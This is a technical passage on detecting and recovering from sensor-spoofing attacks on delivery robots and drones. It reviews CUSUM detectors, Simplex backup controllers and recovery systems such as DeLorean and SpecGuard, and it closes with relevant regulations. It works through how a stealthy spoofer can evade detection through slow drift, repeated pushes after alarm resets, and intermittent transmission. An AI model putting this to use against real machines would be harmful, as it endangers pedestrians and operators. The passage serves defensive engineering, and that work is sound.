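A detector can use different settings near a hazard than in open space. Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), argue that when a machine is close to an unsafe state, faster detection is worth more false alarms. Their detector runs a CUSUM test on the difference between each measurement and a neural network's prediction, and adjusts the test's allowance as the detection deadline changes.

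To estimate the deadline, the software finds the fastest change in each sensor's values during recorded driving. It then calculates how soon the current value could become unsafe at that rate. For example, if a car never accelerated faster than 3 m/s² in the recordings and speeds above 30 m/s are unsafe, then at 24 m/s it could reach an unsafe speed in two seconds. The software then uses a lookup table, made in advance from test attacks, to choose an allowance that should let it detect an attack within that time.

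The researchers used about two and a half hours of data from an ordinary passenger car and added six kinds of simulated attack, each lasting ten seconds. With allowances from 0.2 to 0.8, the detector missed none of them. The delays depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Simulated attack | Delay at allowance 0.2 | Delay at 0.5 | Delay at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added to the reading | 0.30 s | 0.53 s | 1.40 s |
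| Reading set to a fixed value | 1.31 s | 1.98 s | 3.13 s |
| Reading changed gradually | 1.57 s | 2.09 s | 2.56 s |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.42 s | 2.24 s | 4.63 s |

The detector also met a five-second deadline in all six scenarios, while a detector with a fixed time window raised every alarm too late. The comparison favours CUSUM because the fixed-window detector could raise an alarm only at the end of its window.

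The evidence for shorter deadlines is less clear. Akowuah and Kong report that their detector catches the gradual attack within one second when the allowance is at most 0.25, but their table of delays gives 1.57 seconds at 0.2. The two results may come from different thresholds. A lookup table made from known attacks also cannot guarantee a detection delay for an attack designed to be slower. Akowuah and Kong assume an attacker who does not know the detector, and they acknowledge that stealthy attacks may succeed.

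Their deadline is also too late for a machine that needs time to stop, because they measure the time until the machine may enter an unsafe state without subtracting braking time. For the delivery robot, this would give 3.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

Another problem is that the estimate starts from the current sensor value, which may be false. If a spoofer makes the car appear to be moving at 15 m/s when it is moving at 24 m/s, the estimated deadline rises from two seconds to five, and the detector switches to a slower setting when it should use a faster one. The deadline should come from measurements that the suspected attack cannot affect.

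Even with a correct deadline, adaptive tuning raises the risk of false alarms. If the delivery robot lowers its allowance from 1.3 to 1.0, the stealthy spoofer can push it at only 0.10 m/s and needs five seconds to get it to the kerb. But the guaranteed interval between false alarms falls from over 110 hours to less than three minutes. If the robot used this setting for only 1 per cent of its driving time, such as near busy roads, the interval would be about four and a half hours. That might be acceptable if each alarm only made the robot slow down.

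### Lower speed, wider margins and averaged fixes

The delivery robot can also gain time by driving differently. The table shows how likely the sensor comparison is to detect the 0.13 m/s attack before the deadline when it averages ten fixes at a time. With an alarm threshold of 5 sigma, false alarms are again about 48 hours apart under Gaussian noise.

| Speed | Clearance | Braking | Deadline | Average gap at the deadline | Attacks detected in time |
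|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | Gentle | 1.8 s | 3.0 sigma | 2% |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | Gentle | 2.8 s | 4.6 sigma | 33% |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | Full | 3.3 s | 5.2 sigma | 60% |
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m | Gentle | 3.8 s | 5.8 sigma | 78% |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.75 m | Gentle | 4.8 s | 6.9 sigma | 97% |

Averaging strengthens the evidence at 1.8 seconds from 1.7 to 3.0 sigma, but does not solve the problem alone. A wider clearance helps most, because it gives the gap more time to grow. This is not always possible, since a robot 60 cm wide needs a pavement at least 2.1 m wide to keep 0.75 m clear on each side.

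Halving the forward speed gives the robot only one more second, because it can stop in one second instead of two. It does not change the sideways drift, which the satellite filter and the CUSUM allowance determine. However, the slower robot has to point 15 degrees away from the line of the pavement, instead of 7, to drift at the same rate, which makes the attack easier to detect with a compass and a map.

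*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that a test with a long window reacts slowly and can miss attacks that cause immediate harm. The robot therefore has to run both the ordinary CUSUM test, for abrupt attacks, and the long-average comparison, for slow ones.

An adaptive attacker could slow the attack down. At 5 cm/s, the attack in the last row of the table takes 15 seconds to reach the kerb, and the wheel track accumulates more random error by the deadline. The chance of detecting the attack in time falls from 97 to about 65 per cent. Waiting longer does not strengthen the evidence of a slow attack, so the robot has to correct its wheel track regularly with a known landmark.

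### Slowing down before stopping

The robot doesn't have to choose between driving normally and stopping. With a *graded response*, weak evidence triggers a cheap and reversible action and strong evidence triggers a stop:

| Evidence | Response of the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| The averaged gap exceeds 3 sigma | Slow to 0.5 m/s |
| The gap exceeds 5 sigma, or CUSUM raises an alarm | Brake to a standstill without using the satellite position |
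| The camera and lidar place an obstacle at different distances | Assume the shorter distance |
| The command sent and the command received differ | Cut motor power and engage the mechanical brake |

In the 0.13 m/s attack, the gap reaches 3 sigma after 1.8 seconds on average. The robot then takes one second to slow to half speed. If the gap exceeds 5 sigma by that time, the robot keeps braking and stops just before the kerb. If not, it can delay full braking until 3.6 seconds after the attack began, because this takes only a quarter of a second from half speed. By then, the gap has exceeded 5 sigma in about 70 per cent of attacks.

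The robot can slow down often without losing much time. Ten seconds at half speed delays it by five seconds, so 20 such responses an hour would delay it by less than two minutes. Twenty stops an hour that each required an operator would make the service useless. An attacker can still trigger slowdowns, but gains much less from them than from triggering stops.

The speed limit should not depend on the planner, which may be acting on false data. Werner and colleagues describe a drive function called *safely-limited speed*, in which a monitor detects any speed above a set limit and stops the motor. They note that no single speed is safe for every machine, so the engineer has to set the limit based on the machine's surroundings and stopping distance.

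The shorter-distance rule prevents a sticker from hiding an obstacle that the lidar detects, but it also lets an attacker stop the robot by making a false obstacle appear in either sensor. Stopping for a false obstacle is usually less harmful than missing a real one on a pavement, but braking hard for one on a motorway could cause a crash.

### A simple controller in reserve

An AI model is too complex for engineers to prove that it will always behave safely. The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gets around this problem by pairing a complex main controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A decision unit normally lets the main controller run the machine, but switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

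In Simplex, a backup controller takes over completely from the main one, whereas a safety filter corrects individual commands and leaves the main controller in charge. The backup may drive less efficiently than the main controller, or it may only stop the machine.

The condition for switching is stricter than "the machine is still safe". Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine to a safe state without causing harm on the way. If the decision unit checks the state every $\Delta$ seconds, it may leave the main controller in charge only if

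$$x(t+\Delta) \in \mathcal R \quad \text{for every command the main controller might give}$$

and the machine also stays safe in between. Otherwise, the next check could come too late.

Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s². An immediate stop takes 0.25 m. But the decision unit checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The robot would then cover 0.11 m, reach 1.2 m/s and need another 0.36 m to stop. The decision unit must therefore switch to the backup when the wall is 0.47 m away. If the distance measurement could be wrong by 0.3 m, it must switch at a measured distance of 0.77 m.

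That last step matters most in an attack, because a proof about the backup controller assumes that its measurements are correct within a known error. If the backup uses the spoofed satellite position to steer back to the middle of the pavement, it steers the robot into the road, even though it follows its verified algorithm correctly. This attack would not affect a backup that brakes in a straight line using wheel speeds and an ultrasonic distance sensor.

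The decision unit needs the same independence. If it calculates the distance to the kerb from the satellite position, it will get a wide margin and leave the main controller in charge. It should also run on a separate computer with its own connection to the brakes. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the main computer could block the switch.

Simplex still needs attack detection. The backup can prevent a collision whatever the main controller commands, but only if the decision unit can identify which measurements are reliable. The backup can also reduce the harm from an attack that no monitor detects, such as a sticker that makes the AI model command acceleration towards a wall. The ultrasonic sensor still measures the distance to the wall correctly, so the decision unit switches to the backup regardless of why the model made the mistake.

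### When may the robot drive again?

An attack may still be under way when an alarm ends. Akowuah and Kong's algorithm, for example, resets its cumulative sum to zero immediately after each alarm to restart the test. A low value just afterwards is therefore not evidence that the measurements are genuine.

Repeated resets can help an attacker. The delivery robot's CUSUM allows a single push of 8 cm before it reaches its threshold. If the robot restarts after every alarm without checking its position independently, the attacker can repeat the push each time. Seven pushes add up to 56 cm, which is more than the clearance to the kerb.

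Before it returns to normal driving, the robot should meet several conditions:

- An independent measurement, such as a known landmark, confirms its position.
- The software has discarded the state estimate from the attack and started a new one.
- The suspect sensor agrees with the others for a set time, while the robot stands still or moves slowly.
- The robot has saved its sensor data and commands, so that engineers can investigate the cause.

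Niknejad warns that false data can remain in a satellite receiver's memory after the spoofing ends, so the receiver may also need a cold restart. The robot should save its records first in case the restart erases them.

The set time before the robot resumes should be longer than the gaps between transmissions in a plausible attack. If the robot resumes after ten quiet seconds, a spoofer who transmits for one second in every 11 can keep it stopping and starting. But a longer wait also means that each transmission stops the robot for longer, so lengthening the wait is not enough by itself. After two or three alarms in one place, the robot would do better to leave along a route it can follow without satellite positions, or to call an operator.

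Some causes of a stop require a person's approval before the machine restarts. If the commands sent and received differed, an intruder may still have access to the network, and a period without alarms may mean only that the intruder is inactive. A model with a backdoor also remains dangerous after its trigger disappears from view. Machine designers already separate permission to restart from the restart itself, so releasing an emergency stop button permits a restart but does not set the machine moving.

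### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life and to build in measures that detect and prevent attacks. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It covers road vehicles, so it generally doesn't apply to a robot that stays on the pavement.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a UN working party adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope in September 2026, and the UN's vehicle regulation forum is due to vote on it in March 2027. The working party also adopted guidance on converted vehicles. Under the July draft, a converted vehicle needs a new approval unless the manufacturer has clear evidence that the original is still valid. This could affect a company that fits self-driving equipment to an approved van.

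ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. BSI, the UK's standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, so it would not be enough for an arm mounted on a moving base. OSHA's manual still refers to the 2011 edition, so an American company could easily mistake that edition for the current one.

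The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. According to AIplusInfo's *introduction to robot safety standards*, the regulation also creates a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI. A neural network that decides when to stop a robot could therefore need a stricter assessment than a CUSUM test that does the same job.

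The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital components, but not vehicles approved under EU type-approval rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The act's main design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty makes saved attack data more valuable, because a manufacturer cannot easily report an incident that its robots recorded only as an unexplained stop.

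None of these rules sets a maximum detection delay for an attack. A single limit would make little sense, because the delivery robot's deadline ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 seconds depending on its speed and clearance. The manufacturer has to calculate the deadline for each situation and show by testing that the monitor meets it.

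## Continuing to operate after a sensor is rejected

A drone that receives false satellite positions still has to fly somewhere and land, so it needs a usable estimate of its position. *Recovery* is control that keeps a machine's behaviour acceptable while an attack continues. For the delivery robot, acceptable behaviour means staying on the pavement and not hitting anyone, even if the parcel arrives late.

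### Recovery, fault tolerance and stopping

Fault tolerance keeps a machine working after random failures, usually by duplicating parts. But duplicates give little protection against an attacker who falsifies all of them at once.

*Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on a 3DR Solo, a quadrotor with three gyroscopes. While the drone hovered, code running on it imitated an acoustic attack by changing the measured roll rate to 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) a second. The controller corrected for a rotation that was not happening, and the drone turned over and crashed.

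An alarm alone would not have saved the Solo, because even an emergency landing depends on the roll rate. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) warns that a drone that lands at once may come down in a dangerous place or where the attacker can seize it.

A machine therefore needs recovery when it has to move to reach a safe state, as the delivery robot does halfway across a road.

### The four steps

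Recovery from a false sensor has four steps:

1. Decide which sensor is false.
2. Discard the estimates that it has already contaminated.
3. Rebuild the present state from data recorded before the attack.
4. Steer by this substitute estimate.

The need to discard old estimates is easy to overlook. If a stealthy spoofer pushes the delivery robot sideways at 0.13 m/s and the alarm comes after three seconds, the robot is 39 cm closer to the kerb than its position estimate indicates. If the software only ignores later satellite fixes, the estimate stays wrong and the robot drives on with 11 cm to spare.

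The software should instead start from an estimate made before the attack and update it by running the Kalman filter's prediction step for each cycle until the alarm, without the false sensor's corrections. The inputs to this step can be the recorded commands or, on the robot, the recorded wheel movements. The updated estimate correctly places the robot 39 cm towards the kerb, and the controller steers it back to the middle.

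### Software sensors and PID-Piper

Choi and colleagues' *software sensors* predict what each physical sensor should measure. They take the state predicted by a fitted model like the one in the control-invariant detector and convert it into readings. For example, they use the predicted altitude to calculate the air pressure that the barometer should measure.

On the Solo, the software resets these predictions to the measured values every 575 milliseconds so that model errors do not build up. It also uses the average error in one period to correct for wind in the next. If the accumulated difference between predicted and measured readings exceeds a threshold within a period, the software substitutes the predicted reading for the measured one, and the ordinary controller continues to fly the drone.

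Choi and colleagues report that the method recovered all six of their test vehicles, two of them real, from every attack they tried. Gyroscopes were the hardest sensors to replace. When all of them gave false readings, the software also needed the accelerometer and compass to estimate the drone's angles. The researchers intend the substitute to work only for a limited time, or until the drone has landed.

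The frequent resets are also a weakness, because each one copies any error in the real sensor into the prediction. A slow attack could therefore corrupt the substitute readings before the alarm goes off. Choi and colleagues assume that an outside attacker cannot track the drone's internal readings closely enough to stay below the alarm threshold.

*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the controller's commands instead of the sensor's readings. The same network detects attacks and takes over from the main controller during them. Dash and Pattabiraman say it is meant to complete the mission, not just prevent a crash. *PID-Piper* was tested on six vehicles, three of them real.

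### Keeping the sensors that still work

Some recovery methods discard every sensor after an alarm because they do not identify which ones are false. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method on a Pixhawk drone that was receiving false satellite and accelerometer data. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 m. Without live altitude measurements, the software calculated that it was still too low, so the drone climbed to 18 m. A later attack during the landing caused it to land 15 m from its destination.

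Their own system, DeLorean, first identifies the false sensors. For each quantity $x$ that a sensor helps to estimate, such as position or roll angle, it calculates the change between successive estimates and compares it with a limit from attack-free missions:

$$e_t = |x_t - x_{t-1}|, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{median}(e) + 3\,\operatorname{sd}(e)$$

If the change exceeds $\delta$ in two comparisons in a row, DeLorean classifies the corresponding sensor as false. It reconstructs only the quantities that depend on that sensor and takes the rest from live measurements. A recovery controller then steers the vehicle. In a similar mission with the same two sensors under attack, the Pixhawk strayed at most 1.5 m during take-off and landed at its destination.

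The researchers also compared DeLorean with other methods on simulated vehicles. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Types of sensor falsified | Software sensors | PID-Piper | All sensors discarded | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
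| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

With one false sensor, DeLorean lengthened missions by 2.4 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the method that discards all sensors. This advantage disappears when all five types of sensor are false, because DeLorean then has no reliable sensors to keep. On four real vehicles, it succeeded in every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack and in 80 per cent with all five.

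A 10 m error may be acceptable for a drone over a field, but the delivery robot would be in the road long before its error reached 10 m. The tests also had no obstacles, and the researchers simulated the attacks in software.

DeLorean's diagnosis also works much better on sudden attacks than on slow ones, because it looks for large changes between successive estimates. On the Pixhawk, the limit for horizontal position was 3.4 m in one direction and 5.1 m in the other. The spoofer who pushes the delivery robot at 0.13 m/s changes its position by 1.3 cm per fix. If DeLorean's limit on the robot were much larger than 1.3 cm, the diagnosis would classify a correct alarm as false.

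Dismissing alarms is useful when they are false. In 20 simulated missions with wind but no attack, DeLorean's diagnosis was wrong in 5 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for diagnoses based on ordinary residuals, a difference of only two or three missions.

### Recovery that follows the mission's rules

A drone can avoid crashing and still fly somewhere dangerous. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman flew a simulated drone at 30 m with a minimum altitude of 25 m and attacked its gyroscope. An earlier recovery controller prevented a crash but let the drone sink to 15 m, where it could have hit a building.

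Their system, SpecGuard, trains a recovery controller to follow such rules. An engineer first writes each rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One operator means a condition must always hold, as in "always stay more than 5 m from obstacles". Another means it must hold at some point within a set time, as in "reach this waypoint within a minute".

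The controller then learns by trial and error in simulation, and a reward after each action measures how well it followed the rules. For an obstacle at distance $d$, the reward is

$$\rho(d) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-5)}} - 1 & d < 5 \text{ m}\\[2mm] 1 & d > 5 \text{ m}\end{cases}$$

With $k = 1$, the reward is −0.46 at 4 m and −0.96 at 1 m, so the controller can learn that moving away from the obstacle is better. A reward that depended only on whether the drone broke the rule would be the same at both distances. Controllers trained with that simpler reward broke about 25 per cent of the rules even without an attack, while those trained with the graded reward broke none in 500 missions.

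SpecGuard uses DeLorean's method to rebuild the state and takes over from the main controller only after an alarm. Against sudden attacks on one type of sensor, it completed 92.1 per cent of missions within 5 m of the final waypoint, with no collisions. The five earlier methods compared with it completed 37.5 to 46 per cent.

DeLorean completed about 46 per cent of missions in this comparison, although it had completed every mission with a single false sensor in its own tests. The two success rates do not measure the same ability, because the new tests included obstacles and halved the permitted final error. Collisions accounted for 81 per cent of DeLorean's failures in the new tests. The controller may also have differed, since Dash and colleagues describe DeLorean as steering with the vehicle's original controller, while the earlier tests used a special recovery controller.

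Another test suggests that a good substitute estimate is not enough. When the researchers kept SpecGuard's method of rebuilding the state but returned control to the drone's ordinary controller, the success rate fell to 45.8 per cent. They attribute the drop to that controller's tendency to overcorrect during an attack.

SpecGuard also ran on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each. The drone completed 90 per cent of its missions and the rover completed all of them. Neither crashed, but with only 40 missions in total, the true crash rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

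Like a safety filter, these rules depend on correct measurements. The software checks a boundary rule against the substitute position, so if that position is wrong, the drone could cross the boundary while the software calculates that it is still inside. When the researchers attacked the satellite receiver and gyroscope together, SpecGuard failed to prevent 24 per cent of the violations they tried to cause, compared with 13.5 per cent when they attacked one type of sensor.

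SpecGuard's controller is a learned policy, but its input is a list of 12 numbers for position, velocity, acceleration and orientation. Software can replace a false position in that list without changing the other numbers. A VLA model receives camera images, and reconstructing what the camera should show is much harder than predicting a position. Masking an adversarial patch only removes the false part of the image, without reconstructing what was behind it.

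### How long is a substitute estimate good enough?

Suppose the delivery robot has rejected its satellite receiver and now calculates its position from the rotation of its wheels. If this estimate drifts sideways by 1 per cent of the distance driven, the error reaches the 0.5 m clearance after 50 m, or 50 seconds at 1 m/s.

The robot actually has less time, because the substitute is already inaccurate when the alarm comes. Let $c$ be the clearance, $e_0$ the error in the stored estimate, $q$ the error per metre, $v$ the speed and $T_a$ the age of the stored estimate. The total error after a further time $T$ is $e_0 + qv(T_a + T)$, which reaches the clearance when

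$$T = \frac{c - e_0}{qv} - T_a$$

If the stored estimate is 15 seconds old and may be wrong by 10 cm, the robot has 25 seconds left. Random wheel error would reduce this further. Twenty-five seconds is enough to finish a road crossing but not to drive 200 m back to a depot.

Slowing to 0.5 m/s doubles the remaining time to 50 seconds, but the robot still covers only 25 m. Slowing down can even shorten the distance it covers if the error grows with time. Suppose the robot takes its heading from a gyroscope that drifts by 0.05 degrees a second, and has no other error. At 1 m/s, it uses up the clearance after 34 seconds and 34 m. At 0.5 m/s, it has 48 seconds but covers only 24 m.

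A drone has no wheel rotations to measure, so it may have to calculate its movement from acceleration. If its accelerometer is wrong by 0.05 m/s², the position error after $t$ seconds is $0.025\,t^2$ metres. Descending from 50 m at 2 m/s takes 25 seconds, so the drone could land nearly 16 m from its target. It therefore needs a landing site with at least that much free space on every side.

Because of these limits, recovery has to be planned so that the machine reaches a safe state in the time available. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020) describes how to calculate commands that bring a machine into a target region while avoiding unsafe states. The method guarantees this only if the machine's real behaviour stays within a fixed distance of what its model predicts, so an engineer has to establish how long it will.

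The time limit no longer applies if another sensor that is not under attack measures the same quantity. Attacks on the barometer caused no rule violations under SpecGuard, because the drone could still get its altitude from the satellite receiver and an optical sensor. *Recovery-by-Learning* also uses this overlap between different sensors, with a neural network that does not need to be given equations of motion. On the delivery robot, the time limit would start again each time the camera recognises a landmark.

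The published experiments provide little evidence about long attacks. In the flights that the DeLorean and SpecGuard papers describe in detail, the attacks lasted between about 10 and 30 seconds.

### When the software discards the honest sensor

Rejecting the wrong sensor can make an attack worse. Suppose a spoofer makes a robot's satellite fixes disagree with its wheel odometry. The software cannot determine from these two sources alone which is false, and it discards the wheel data. The robot now steers by the false position alone, and the spoofer no longer has to keep the false motion close to what the wheels measure.

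The software can make the opposite mistake on ice, with no attacker involved. If it discards the genuine satellite fixes while the wheels slip as in the earlier example, the position error grows by 20 cm a second. After ten seconds the robot is 2 m behind its calculated position, so it turns the next corner 2 m too early. The ice would have been harmless if the software had kept using the satellite fixes.

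DeLorean's results show that a wrong diagnosis is not always serious. With three types of sensor under attack, its diagnosis was correct in only 80 per cent of cases on two of the real vehicles, yet every mission succeeded. But a mission could count as a success even if the vehicle finished almost 10 m off target, so smaller errors from a wrong diagnosis would not lower the success rate.

The delivery robot can gain time by not choosing between the sensors immediately. If it keeps the midpoint between its satellite position and its wheel-based position in the middle of the pavement, its true position is off by only half the gap between them, whichever sensor is false. If the gap grows at 0.13 m/s, the robot reaches the kerb after 7.7 seconds, instead of 3.8 seconds if it followed the false sensor. It can use the extra time to brake or look for a landmark.

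### When the attack is older than the stored data

Recovery from stored data assumes that some of the data is clean. DeLorean records estimates in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the current window and uses the previous one. The researchers chose windows long enough for their detector to catch a steady, stealthy attack within one.

The stored window may still contain data from the attack, because an attack can start near the end of one window and trigger the alarm in the next. This seems to have happened in one of the paper's simulations, where a gradually increasing attack began 10 seconds into a drone's flight and triggered the alarm at 25 seconds. With 15.5-second windows, the last 5.5 seconds of the stored window were contaminated.

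The drone still recovered and held its altitude of 20 m. By then the attack had moved it 3.3 m off course, which Dash and colleagues consider negligible. An error of that size in a stored position would make recovery useless for the delivery robot.

Suppose a spoofer makes the robot's position estimate drift by 1.7 cm/s, and the alarm comes after 25 seconds. The oldest stored estimate is 15 seconds old, so the robot recorded it ten seconds into the attack. By then the drift had added 17 cm of error, which raises $e_0$ from 0.10 m to 0.27 m and cuts the time left from 25 seconds to 8. More dangerously, the software still calculates 25 seconds because it treats the stored estimate as unaffected by the attack.

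Storing more data takes little memory, as DeLorean needed only about half a megabyte. But an older estimate is less useful, because the wheel error accumulates from the moment the robot records the estimate. In the example above, an estimate 40 seconds old would leave no time.

The software should therefore go back to the last position that an independent source, such as a landmark, confirmed. If the calculation from there leaves too little time, the robot should stop at once. DeLorean also assumes that no attack is under way when the vehicle starts, because otherwise it would have no clean data to return to. The delivery robot could meet that condition by starting each trip from a dock whose position is in its map.
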